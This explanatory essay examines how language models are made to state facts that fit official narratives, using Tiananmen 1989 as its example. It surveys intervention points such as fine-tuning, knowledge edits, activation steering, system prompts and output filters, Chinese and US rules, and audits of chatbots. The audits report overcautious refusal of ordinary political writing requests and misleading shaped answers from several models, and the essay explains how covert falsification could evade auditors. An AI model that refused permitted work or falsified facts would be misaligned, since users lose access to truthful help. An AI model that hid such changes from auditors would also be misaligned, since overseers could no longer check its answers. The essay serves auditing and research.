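# Shaping what AI models state as fact to fit official narratives, and how auditors can detect it

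## How a model comes to state a fact, and where that can be changed

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, answer factual questions in fluent prose, and readers often have no easy way to see where an answer came from. Governments have long tried to control what people learn about sensitive events from newspapers, schoolbooks and search engines, and they now try to do the same with language models. An official narrative is the account of an event or issue that a government promotes or requires. A contested fact is a matter on which the official narrative departs from what independent evidence supports. Much of the research on this subject uses the same example, the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?"

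The basic events are not in serious dispute outside the official narrative. On 3 and 4 June 1989, Chinese troops opened fire in and around Tiananmen Square to end seven weeks of student-led protests for political reform, as Reuters recounts in *China, US clash over Tiananmen anniversary; Taiwan says face up to history* (2026). Much of the killing took place on the streets leading to the square. The death toll is far less certain. The Chinese authorities counted 200 to 300 dead, including soldiers, and other estimates run from 400 to more than 2,000, according to Lory and Blackburn (2026) in *Beijing slams US comments on Tiananmen Square crackdown as 'smear' of China*. A British diplomatic cable put the toll at 10,000, a figure the ambassador's source had heard from a friend on China's State Council, according to the BBC's *Tiananmen Square protest death toll 'was 10,000'*. The China Project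 rejects that figure in *No, 10,000 were not killed in China's 1989 Tiananmen crackdown* (2017), so a model that contradicted Beijing by stating it could still be wrong.

By 2019 the Chinese government was describing the 1989 Tiananmen protests in milder terms, but it still treated the matter as closed. In 1989 it called them a "counter-revolutionary riot" by a "very small number of people", according to Lory and Blackburn. Thirty years later, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on June 4, 2019*, the spokesman called them a "political disturbance" and said the government had "already drawn a clear conclusion" on it.

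A model that receives the question can respond in roughly five ways. The wordings here are illustrations, not quotations.

| Response | What it might look like | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Troops fired on civilians to end weeks of student-led protest. Hundreds died, perhaps more than two thousand; nobody has an exact count. | Accurate answer |
| Refusing | I can't discuss that. Let's talk about something else. | Refusal |
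| Accurate, with key facts left out | Students gathered in the square that spring to call for reform. The protests ended in early June. | Shaped answer, by omission |
| Framed in official terms | The government took decisive measures against a political disturbance and restored order. | Shaped answer, by framing |
| False | The army held a parade in the square that month, and nobody came to harm. | Shaped answer, by false statement |

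A refusal openly declines to answer, while a shaped answer responds but follows an official narrative through framing, omission or false statement. The mildest cases can be hard to spot. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) includes a model's answer about 4 June in which one sentence says that the government "took a firm stance against the protests, deploying security forces to suppress dissent". That sentence is true but does not mention that anyone died. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the blatant example of a model that describes the Tank Man photograph, in which a lone man blocks a column of tanks, as "a military parade".

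Selective falsification means deliberately making a model give that last kind of response, so that it states falsehoods about chosen facts but stays accurate elsewhere. That accuracy gives a user who has checked the model on chemistry, cooking and the French Revolution good reason to trust it on 1989 as well.

A model that gives the wrong year because it never learned the right one has made an ordinary mistake, which is outside the scope of this section. An answer that merely mentions the official position has not necessarily been shaped to fit it either. Under one of the grading instructions in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), a falsehood that the answer presents only as somebody else's view does not count as an error. The paper's scoring method also gives a workable way to separate omission from falsehood.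 It lists facts for each question and marks each fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted. For a question on the symbols people use to remember 4 June, the list includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and Tank Man. A checklist like this can miss framing, since an answer can mention every fact and still describe the dead as rioters. Yang and colleagues therefore score framing separately from refusal, and ask whether a response endorses the official narrative, substitutes another subject or account, or deflects.

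### From a question to an answer

Given a text made up of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) for every possible next token. After "In June 1989, Chinese troops opened", a model might give "fire" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other tokens. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process doesn't look up what happened in Beijing unless the operator has attached a search tool. Because the choice of tokens is random, the same question can produce an accurate answer on one try and an answer shaped to fit an official narrative on the next.

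The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set them in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. If many documents put "Tiananmen" close to "1989", "students" and "tanks", the weights come to encode those associations. Pretraining rewards predicting the text correctly, with no separate test of whether the text is true.

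A model fresh from pretraining continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations, then adjusting it further with rewards for the kinds of answer they prefer. This stage includes refusal training, in which examples or rewards teach the model to decline certain questions. Cyberey and Evans (2025) point out in *Steering the CensorShip* that safety training and censorship have the same objective, to stop a model from producing what its trainer does not want, and that people will call a given restriction one or the other depending on their values. The method that teaches a model to decline a request for a bomb recipe would work equally well for a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

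A model turns a question into probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, transforms it using the weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The model computes new activations for every text, using the same weights each time. The 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 examined in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) has 28 layers, each of which produces 3,584 numbers per token.

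A model can therefore hold information that it leaves out of its answer. A transcript in *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek-R1, shows this because R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, the model goes through the protests from April, martial law in May and the crackdown of 3 and 4 June in its reasoning, then settles on a reply without these details. Techniques for bringing out knowledge that a model holds but does not normally state are called elicitation.

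### Directions and lookups

Researchers who want to change an answer from the inside mostly rely on one of two pictures of how a model stores things.

One picture treats the activations at a given layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that tracks a concept or behaviour, such as political sensitivity. The usual recipe for finding one is simple. Frank takes 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 matched prompts on other subjects, records the activations at the last token of each, averages each group and subtracts:

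v = (mean activation, sensitive prompts) − (mean activation, control prompts)

The vector v points from "ordinary question" towards "sensitive question". The dot product of a new prompt's activations with v, scaled to length one, measures how far the prompt lies in that direction. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from the activations, works similarly, except that an algorithm fits its vector to labelled examples. Researchers can also use v to change the model's behaviour. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs pushes its behaviour one way, and subtracting it, or removing that component altogether, pushes it the other way. However, v may not isolate the intended concept. If the sensitive prompts are also longer or angrier than the controls, v will reflect length and anger too.

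The other picture concerns single facts. Most layers contain two main parts: an attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately using large matrices with a simple non-linear step between them. On one influential view, some of these matrices work as a lookup from a subject to its attributes. By the end of the phrase "Tiananmen Square", the activations form a pattern that acts as a key. The matrix maps this key to a value, a vector that is added to the activations and makes "Beijing" or "1989" more probable later on. If that is right, a small change to the matrix could attach a new value to the old key without affecting other subjects. The lookup is a simplification, because the same matrices handle a vast number of subjects and a fact may well be stored or supported in several layers.

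The two pictures suit different aims. A direction covers a whole class of questions, while a lookup entry concerns one subject.

### Six places to change an answer

Cyberey and Evans divide the means of control into those a developer applies during training and those an operator applies while the model runs. Across these two groups there are six main points of intervention. The first three affect the model's weights, and the last three apply only when somebody uses the model.

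1. Selecting, removing or adding pretraining text alters the associations that the weights form in the first place. The developer does this directly, and anyone who publishes on the web at sufficient scale, a government included, can attempt it from outside.

2. Fine-tuning alters many weights a little, through further training on chosen material: refusals, officially framed answers, or, in synthetic document fine-tuning, many generated texts that all treat a chosen claim as true. The developer can do it, and so can anyone with suitable hardware who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights.

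3. A knowledge edit is a small, targeted change to the weights, often calculated directly from a formula, that makes the model give a different answer about one fact. It takes the ability to overwrite the weights, which the developer has, as does anyone who alters a copy of an open-weight model and passes it on.

4. Activation steering adds or removes a direction while the model runs and leaves the stored weights as they were. Whoever runs the model on their own machines can do it, and Cyberey and Evans imagine a vendor that sets the strength differently for different groups of users.

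5. A system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually does not see, alters only the text that the model receives before the question. Any company that builds a product on a model can write one, with no access to the weights.

6. An output filter is a separate program, sometimes a second language model, that checks the finished answer and blocks or replaces it. The operator of the service controls it, and the model underneath stays unchanged.

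The term "representation-level interventions" covers knowledge edits and activation steering, but not ordinary training. The boundary is not always sharp, since a developer can make the removal of a direction permanent by changing the weights. Each point of intervention can also lead to more than one kind of response. Fine-tuning can produce refusals or falsehoods, steering can strengthen or weaken refusal, and a developer can use a system prompt to request either a particular framing or silence.

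The methods do differ in where they leave evidence. Changes to the training data, fine-tuning and knowledge edits all alter the weights, so their effects are present in every copy of the model. Run-time steering, system prompts and filters are applied by the service that runs the model. A downloaded model may therefore answer a question differently from the same model on the company's website, and examining the downloaded file would not show why.

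### What an auditor can see

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. They can rephrase a question, ask it in Chinese and in English, repeat it many times, or compare the answers with those of other models, but they have to infer the cause of a suspicious answer from the pattern. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the weights and activations, for example by running a probe, looking for a direction, or comparing the weights with those of an earlier version if one is available. Anyone with the hardware can do this for an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation to do it for a closed one. Even an auditor with a complete copy of the weights may know nothing about the system prompt and filter on the website that serves the model.

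A refusal needs little auditing because the user can see that something is missing and look elsewhere. A fluent answer shaped to fit an official narrative gives no such warning, which is Yang and colleagues' main argument for measuring the two separately. Omissions can be harder to check than false statements because they may leave no false sentence to compare with independent evidence.

It is also hard to tell in advance how much work each method will take. Refusals are easy to write because the same polite sentence can answer any question, but the training has to cover every paraphrase of the forbidden question without making the model refuse a tourist who asks for the square's opening hours. A knowledge edit may not need a set of training examples about the event, but a false history has to be consistent across related topics. Tank Man, the candlelight vigils in Hong Kong and the fall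 of Zhao Ziyang, the party leader who lost his post in 1989, are all connected to the same night. If a model gives the new story on one of them and the old story on another, the contradiction reveals the change.

The question is therefore whether changing the facts inside a model takes fewer resources than training the model to refuse, and whether the change is harder to detect.

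## What governments require of model answers

Regulation, as well as cost, affects whether a developer makes a model refuse a question or give a shaped answer. In China, companies that offer chatbots to the public must follow official rules that govern what the model may answer and limit how often it may refuse.

China's basic regulation is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national and personal virtues. It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with "fake and harmful information". Article 7 also requires providers to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Under Article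 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, make corrections through measures such as "model optimization training", and report to the authorities.

Under Article 17, services that can sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on already-filed models had registered with local offices. The totals in November 2025 were 611 and 306, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava.

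Regulators also act against services after launch. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses led to action against more than 14,000 products and the removal of more than 6 million items of illegal information. Those totals cover illegal content in general, so they are poor evidence of how strictly officials police political answers.

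### China's test for models

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard better known as GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the assessment. It has been in force since 1 November 2025 and closely follows *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The drafters of the 2025 version included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, whose own models have to pass the assessment.

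It is somewhat unclear how binding the standard is. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, and the two appendices, which contain the list of risks and the test procedures, are labeled "for Reference", whereas the 2024 version called its list of risks normative. But that version also called for providers to submit an assessment report with their filing, and the introduction to the 2025 version again lists filing as one of its uses. CEIAS treats the tests as a condition of approval. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard into English, questions in its introductory note how enforceable the stricter measures are in an industry that competes so fiercely and updates its models so fast.

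Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two risks apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical advice. Developers anywhere would recognise most of the list. The political entries are in the first group and include subversion, separatism and "harming the national image". The standard does not define the national image or make an exception for true statements, so an accurate account of the killings of June 1989 could fall under this entry.

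To test a model for these risks, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups, and updates it every month. People check the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software checks at least 1,000 using keywords and classifiers. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The 90% requirement applies to "model-generated content", which a note in section 5.1 defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. A provider therefore can't pass by adding an output filter to an unaltered model. A system prompt, activation steering or a change to the weights could still help, because each affects the direct output. Changes made to the weights to pass the test also reach anyone outside China who downloads the model.

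The standard also requires providers to filter all training data to remove "illegal and unhealthy information", and they may not collect from a source if more than 5% of its content is such information. The term mainly covers the first 29 risks, which include harm to the national image, so filtering can remove accurate accounts of an event before training begins. During training, providers may, for example, optimise the model using test questions that provoke risky answers, or use "safety fine-tuning" on labelled examples (section 5.1).

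The requirements for accuracy are looser. Under section 5.2(b), providers must use technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and to reduce errors. The two agree on facts such as the boiling point of water, but mainstream perception of the events of 1989 is likely to be close to the official narrative in a country where the state controls newspapers and schoolbooks. This is an inference, because the standard doesn't define "mainstream perception" and its drafters may have meant only general agreement. Section 5.2(b) also has no pass mark. Assessors check whether the provider has accuracy measures in place, whereas they count risky answers individually. The rules for labelling training data are similarly uneven. If a spot check finds inaccurate content in a batch, annotators relabel the batch, but if it finds illegal content, the provider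 must discard the batch.

### The limit on refusals

Under Section 5.2(d), models must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" and those that "obviously induce the generation of illegal and unhealthy information", and "all other questions shall be answered". The word "obviously" leaves much to the provider's judgement. A cautious company could class even a neutral question, such as "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?", as an inducement.

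Appendix B turns the sentence into two further banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions that it must not refuse, with at least 20 on each of thirteen subjects: China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Heroic martyrs are people the state honours for dying for the country, and defaming them is a crime in China.

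Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. To pass under Part B.2.2, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second. The 2024 version had the same rule and pass marks, but the 2025 version moved the rule from the provider's duties towards users to the requirements for the model's output.

Together, these clauses seem to favour shaped answers over refusals, because a model may not harm China's image or avoid the subject. The clauses would treat the possible responses to a question on a contested fact in the second bank as follows.

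| Response | Test for the 31 risks | Limit on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | May fail, for example as harm to the national image | Passes |
| Refusal | Passes | Counts towards the 5% |
| Shaped answer | Passes | Passes |

CEIAS argues that providers have to prove their models can recognise politically sensitive topics and answer within limits that the state approves.

One weakness in the argument is that the two columns of the table come from different sets of questions. The standard does not require a provider to put questions about 1989 in the second bank. The questions are not public, and CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write them themselves. A company could therefore fill its history quota with questions about the Ming dynasty and the Silk Road, put the Tiananmen crackdown in the bank of questions to refuse, and pass both tests with a model that declines every question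 about the crackdown.

Even a company that chose difficult questions could let its model refuse some of them. If 20 of the 500 questions in its second bank concerned contested historical events, a model that refused only those 20 would have a refusal rate of 4%, within the limit. If it also refused 20 questions on heroic martyrs, the rate would rise to 8% and the model would probably fail. The limit therefore constrains a provider only when sensitive questions make up more than a small part of the bank.

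Chinese models still refuse many political questions in outside tests, which would be surprising if the limit on refusals were strict for those questions. But successive Qwen models from Alibaba have refused less often, which fits a strict limit better.

The standard does not require models to state anything false. It lists "false and harmful information" among the risks and calls for authentic and accurate labels in the data used to train models for their tasks. But a model can meet the standard by omitting facts or framing them favorably, even if every sentence it produces is true. The clearest official request for framing was in the 2024 version, which required providers to check what users typed in order to "guide the model to generate positive" content. The 2025 section on monitoring calls for providers to watch for malicious inputs instead, though Article 5 of the Interim Measures still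 encourages content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting".

When a provider has to let its model answer a contested question, the rules make an answer that fits the official narrative the safest response. But the number of such questions depends on question banks that outsiders can't see, so the rules alone show that providers have an incentive to shape answers without showing how strong it is.

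### American rules on neutrality

The US government also sets conditions on what models state as fact, but its binding rules apply only to the models it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

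Supporters of the order can cite its own examples, such as an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in its images. According to the order, this happened because the model's training put diversity ahead of accuracy. Supporters see a company distorting history for ideological reasons, and they think a government is entitled not to pay for that. They can also argue that the order is mild, because it states that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market and lets a vendor meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

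However, the order's definitions are not neutral. It counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the ideology that distorts AI. Social scientists disagree about how much these concepts explain, and a vendor that wants a federal contract now has a reason to make its model play them down.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a follow-up memo from the White House budget office, repeats the two principles but omits the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and it lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guides and a channel for complaints. The memo contains no question banks or pass marks. Agencies can also ask about training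 steps that affect factuality, about system prompts and filters, and about any changes made to comply with the rules of a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government".

That last item is useful for examining official narratives, because a Chinese developer answering honestly would have to mention GB/T 45654-2025. But agencies do not have to ask for it, it does not cover changes made to please the US government, and the requirements do not cover models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny.

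The FTC (2026), the federal consumer-protection agency, proposed a draft policy in July 2026 that goes beyond procurement. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that, under the draft, a company whose chatbot gives responses that reflect "ideological objectives" may be breaking the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. One target is Colorado's AI law, which the agency says appears to coerce companies into altering their models' outputs. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) asked the agency to withdraw the draft, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would let officials informally pressure developers.

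EFF's objection applies more strongly to the Chinese standard, because China's regulators already have a list of political risks and a numerical test to apply. The American procurement rules have neither, and they let vendors make disclosures instead of changing the model. But in both countries, officials decide whether a model's account of a disputed matter is acceptable, so a vendor that can't predict their judgement has a reason to stay close to the government's known views.

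### The missing technique

Official texts do not show how a particular developer arrived at a particular answer. Section 5.1 of the Chinese standard lists training methods only as examples, so any method that acts before an output filter could have produced a passing model's account of 1989. Chinese inspectors can find out which method was used, because Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms on request. Outside auditors have no such right, and the inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential.

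## What tests of deployed chatbots have found

Outsiders can't demand a developer's training records, but they can question the finished chatbot. Researchers, journalists and government agencies have run many such tests, mostly of Chinese models or of how chatbots respond to Russian claims, and report failure rates from under 10% to about 70%. Much of that spread comes from different definitions of failure. Some tests count refusals, others count false answers, and a few count any answer that repeats a government's claim, even with a warning attached.

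### Refusals and errors in Chinese models

In February 2026, the social scientists Pan and Xu published *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which compared four models from China with five from the United States. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese, and asked all but Baidu's Ernie Bot the same questions in English. The topics came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

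A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". It counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refusals | Completely inaccurate replies |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
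| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| American models (2023–2025) | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

BaiChuan answered far fewer questions than the GPT models, so it may be less accurate than its similar figure in the last column suggests. If the percentages are shares of all replies, BaiChuan was completely wrong on about a fifth of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek on about a third. The Chinese models also wrote shorter replies on average, and BaiChuan's were the shortest at 172 characters. The Chinese models' answers were still shorter after Pan and Xu removed the refusals.

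Some of the wrong answers fit the official narrative by disputing the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as an activist and that everyone should obey the law. Others fit it by leaving out the main point. An answer on internet censorship praised the government for managing the internet lawfully but never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

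Pan and Xu also found fabrications, such as a reply that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This example is weak evidence of selective falsification. The story serves no obvious official narrative, although the Chinese government would like people to forget Liu, and a model trained on very little text about him might well invent something similar. Pan and Xu accept that some of the errors may be ordinary hallucinations.

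Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese models differ from American ones simply because they learned from different text, served a different market or had less computing power. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text had influenced them, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, which a generally weak or overcautious model would not do.

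The timing also suggests that regulation contributed to the refusals. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused least of the four. But ChatGLM has academic origins, which may have mattered as much as the date. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and can't establish that regulation caused the refusals. The models they tested are also old by now, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

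### Filters around the model

Pan and Xu sent their questions through an API, which lets a program query a model directly. Ordinary users get a website or an app, to which the operator may have added further controls. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined five services to find out where these controls act: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. Their paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026 is titled *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*.

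The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to compile 80 potentially sensitive questions, and wrote each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Over a week in March 2025, a program typed all 240 versions into each chatbot's website at roughly human speed, and repeated the whole test five times. The researchers also intercepted and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server, so they could see both what the server sent and what the browser displayed.

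The tests found that a service could block the question before the model answered it, interfere with the web search that supplied material for the answer, or block the answer itself. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao were extremely consistent in blocking the same questions repeatedly. Blocks on answers were much less consistent, and in some cases the user's computer had already received a nearly complete answer before an error message replaced it.

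In those cases an output filter had removed an answer that the model had already given. A tester who recorded only the final message could easily conclude that the developer had trained the model to refuse, and then search the weights for a change that nobody had made. The tester could also misjudge how much work the blocking took, because a company can add a name to a filter or remove it within minutes, without retraining the model.

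Sometimes users can see a chatbot's answer being removed. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) describes its tests of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen. When RSF asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, then the whole text vanished as it began to write "Liu…". This looks like an output filter reacting to Liu Xiaobo's name.

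The cause of other answers in the RSF test is harder to identify. RSF twice asked DeepSeek why Zhang Zhan, a journalist who had documented the Covid outbreak in Wuhan, was in prison. The two replies were nearly identical. Both described China's judiciary as independent and warned about disinformation, and neither named her. Because a model's wording is partly random, RSF suspected that such replies came from a database of official answers. That is possible, but heavy post-training can also produce very uniform answers, as can an operator turning down the randomness.

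Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that DeepSeek refused most often, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. Qwen dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang, as "baseless speculation" and described the camps as vocational training centres. RSF used over 100 prompts on about 30 topics but published no rates, so its test shows that these chatbots can refuse or mislead, but not how often they do.

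Filters can't explain all of the censorship in chatbots. *R1dacted* found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when the model ran on the researchers' own machines, beyond the reach of the company's filters, as CEIAS notes. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* adds that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. These products don't inherit the filter on DeepSeek's website, so any guidance that remains in them is most likely in the model's weights.

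Censorship does not always carry over from one model to another trained on its outputs. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one of DeepSeek's open models answered that there was no evidence that the Uyghur camps existed. A second model, distilled from the first (trained on its outputs), answered that the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Distillation probably gives a developer more chances to lose the official line, on purpose or by accident, than building directly on the original weights, because it adds a round of training.

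### Agreement with official talking points

US officials have tried to measure how official narratives shape chatbots' answers, instead of counting refusals. By July 2025, the State and Commerce Departments were using a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to check how closely Chinese models followed Beijing's talking points, according to *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (Profit by Pakistan Today, 2025).

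In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as a group of American models. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

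Three months later CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It used a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answer to a question endorses. In an invented example, if the talking points were that the army restored order, that few people died, that foreigners stirred up the protest and that the case is closed, an answer that endorsed only the first would score 25%. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and minimally in Spanish and Arabic. Its 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12% because CAISI had enlarged its question set since September.

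CAISI describes a high score as censorship, which is a little confusing. If a model refused every question, its answers would presumably endorse no talking points and it would score zero, although Pan and Xu would rank it as the most censored model. The score is closer to a measure of shaped answers, but it counts only those that endorse a talking point. An account of June 1989 that left out the deaths might also score zero.

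RSF and CAISI seem to disagree about the effect of language, but they tested different things. RSF got nearly the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Chinese, while CAISI found that Kimi's score in Chinese was almost four times its score in English. RSF used consumer chatbots, where a filter can block a subject in every language, and it judged the answers by eye. Differences in the training text for each language could explain some of the gap CAISI found.

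CAISI also belongs to a government that competes openly with China in AI. Its September announcement included the commerce secretary's opinion that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's figures point the same way as Pan and Xu's and shouldn't be dismissed, but the rivalry is a reason to have somebody else check its list of talking points. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a ranking of dozens of models by another government-sponsored body, the Estonian Language Institute. Cook, writing for the think tank CEPA, quotes a warning from Estonia's foreign intelligence service that DeepSeek "conceals key information" about Estonian security and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers. If that is right, the shaping extends well beyond the subjects that China censors at home.

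### American models and foreign leaders

Models can also hold back criticism of governments that have no authority over their developers. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of eight American models and two from DeepSeek. Researchers asked each model to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

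On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
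| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 fulfilled all five requests for a flyer against Donald Trump and all five for one against King Charles. It refused all five requests about Xi Jinping, once saying that it could not criticise "any other political leader". Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, though the request came from an address in Australia. The board warns that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model behaved as it did.

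The board's researchers switched off the cloud providers' safety filters and used the same neutral system prompt throughout, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. Google or Microsoft hosted all ten models, including DeepSeek's two, so the filters that Ablove and colleagues found on DeepSeek's own website could not have caused the refusals. The board could not say how the pattern got into the models, and it produced no evidence that a government had asked for anything. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the board suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies had weighed up risks and liabilities.

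Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, against 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan protects political speech well, so the result is hard to explain if models simply follow local law. Beijing would hardly object to a flyer attacking Taiwan's president, so general caution about places often in the news as flashpoints would explain this result better than deference to any one government.

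Refusing to write a limerick also withholds no facts. When the board's researchers asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. If they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive governments, but they usually cited the danger to protesters. The study gives good evidence that the models are unevenly cautious, but very little that they repeat official narratives.

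### A company changes its own chatbot

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, almost never refuses to answer but has still promoted a political narrative. In May 2025 it began telling users of the social network X about a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI soon said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to direct its response on a political topic, and promised to publish its prompts from then on. Three months earlier, users had found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for that change.

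The known facts point to a change inside the company, and nobody has produced evidence that an official requested it. But an auditor who had only the answers could have argued plausibly that the US government was behind them, because Trump himself had alleged a genocide of white South African farmers that same month and Musk was then working for his administration. The Chinese cases are different because published rules prohibit companies from letting their models say certain things, even if no document orders a particular answer.

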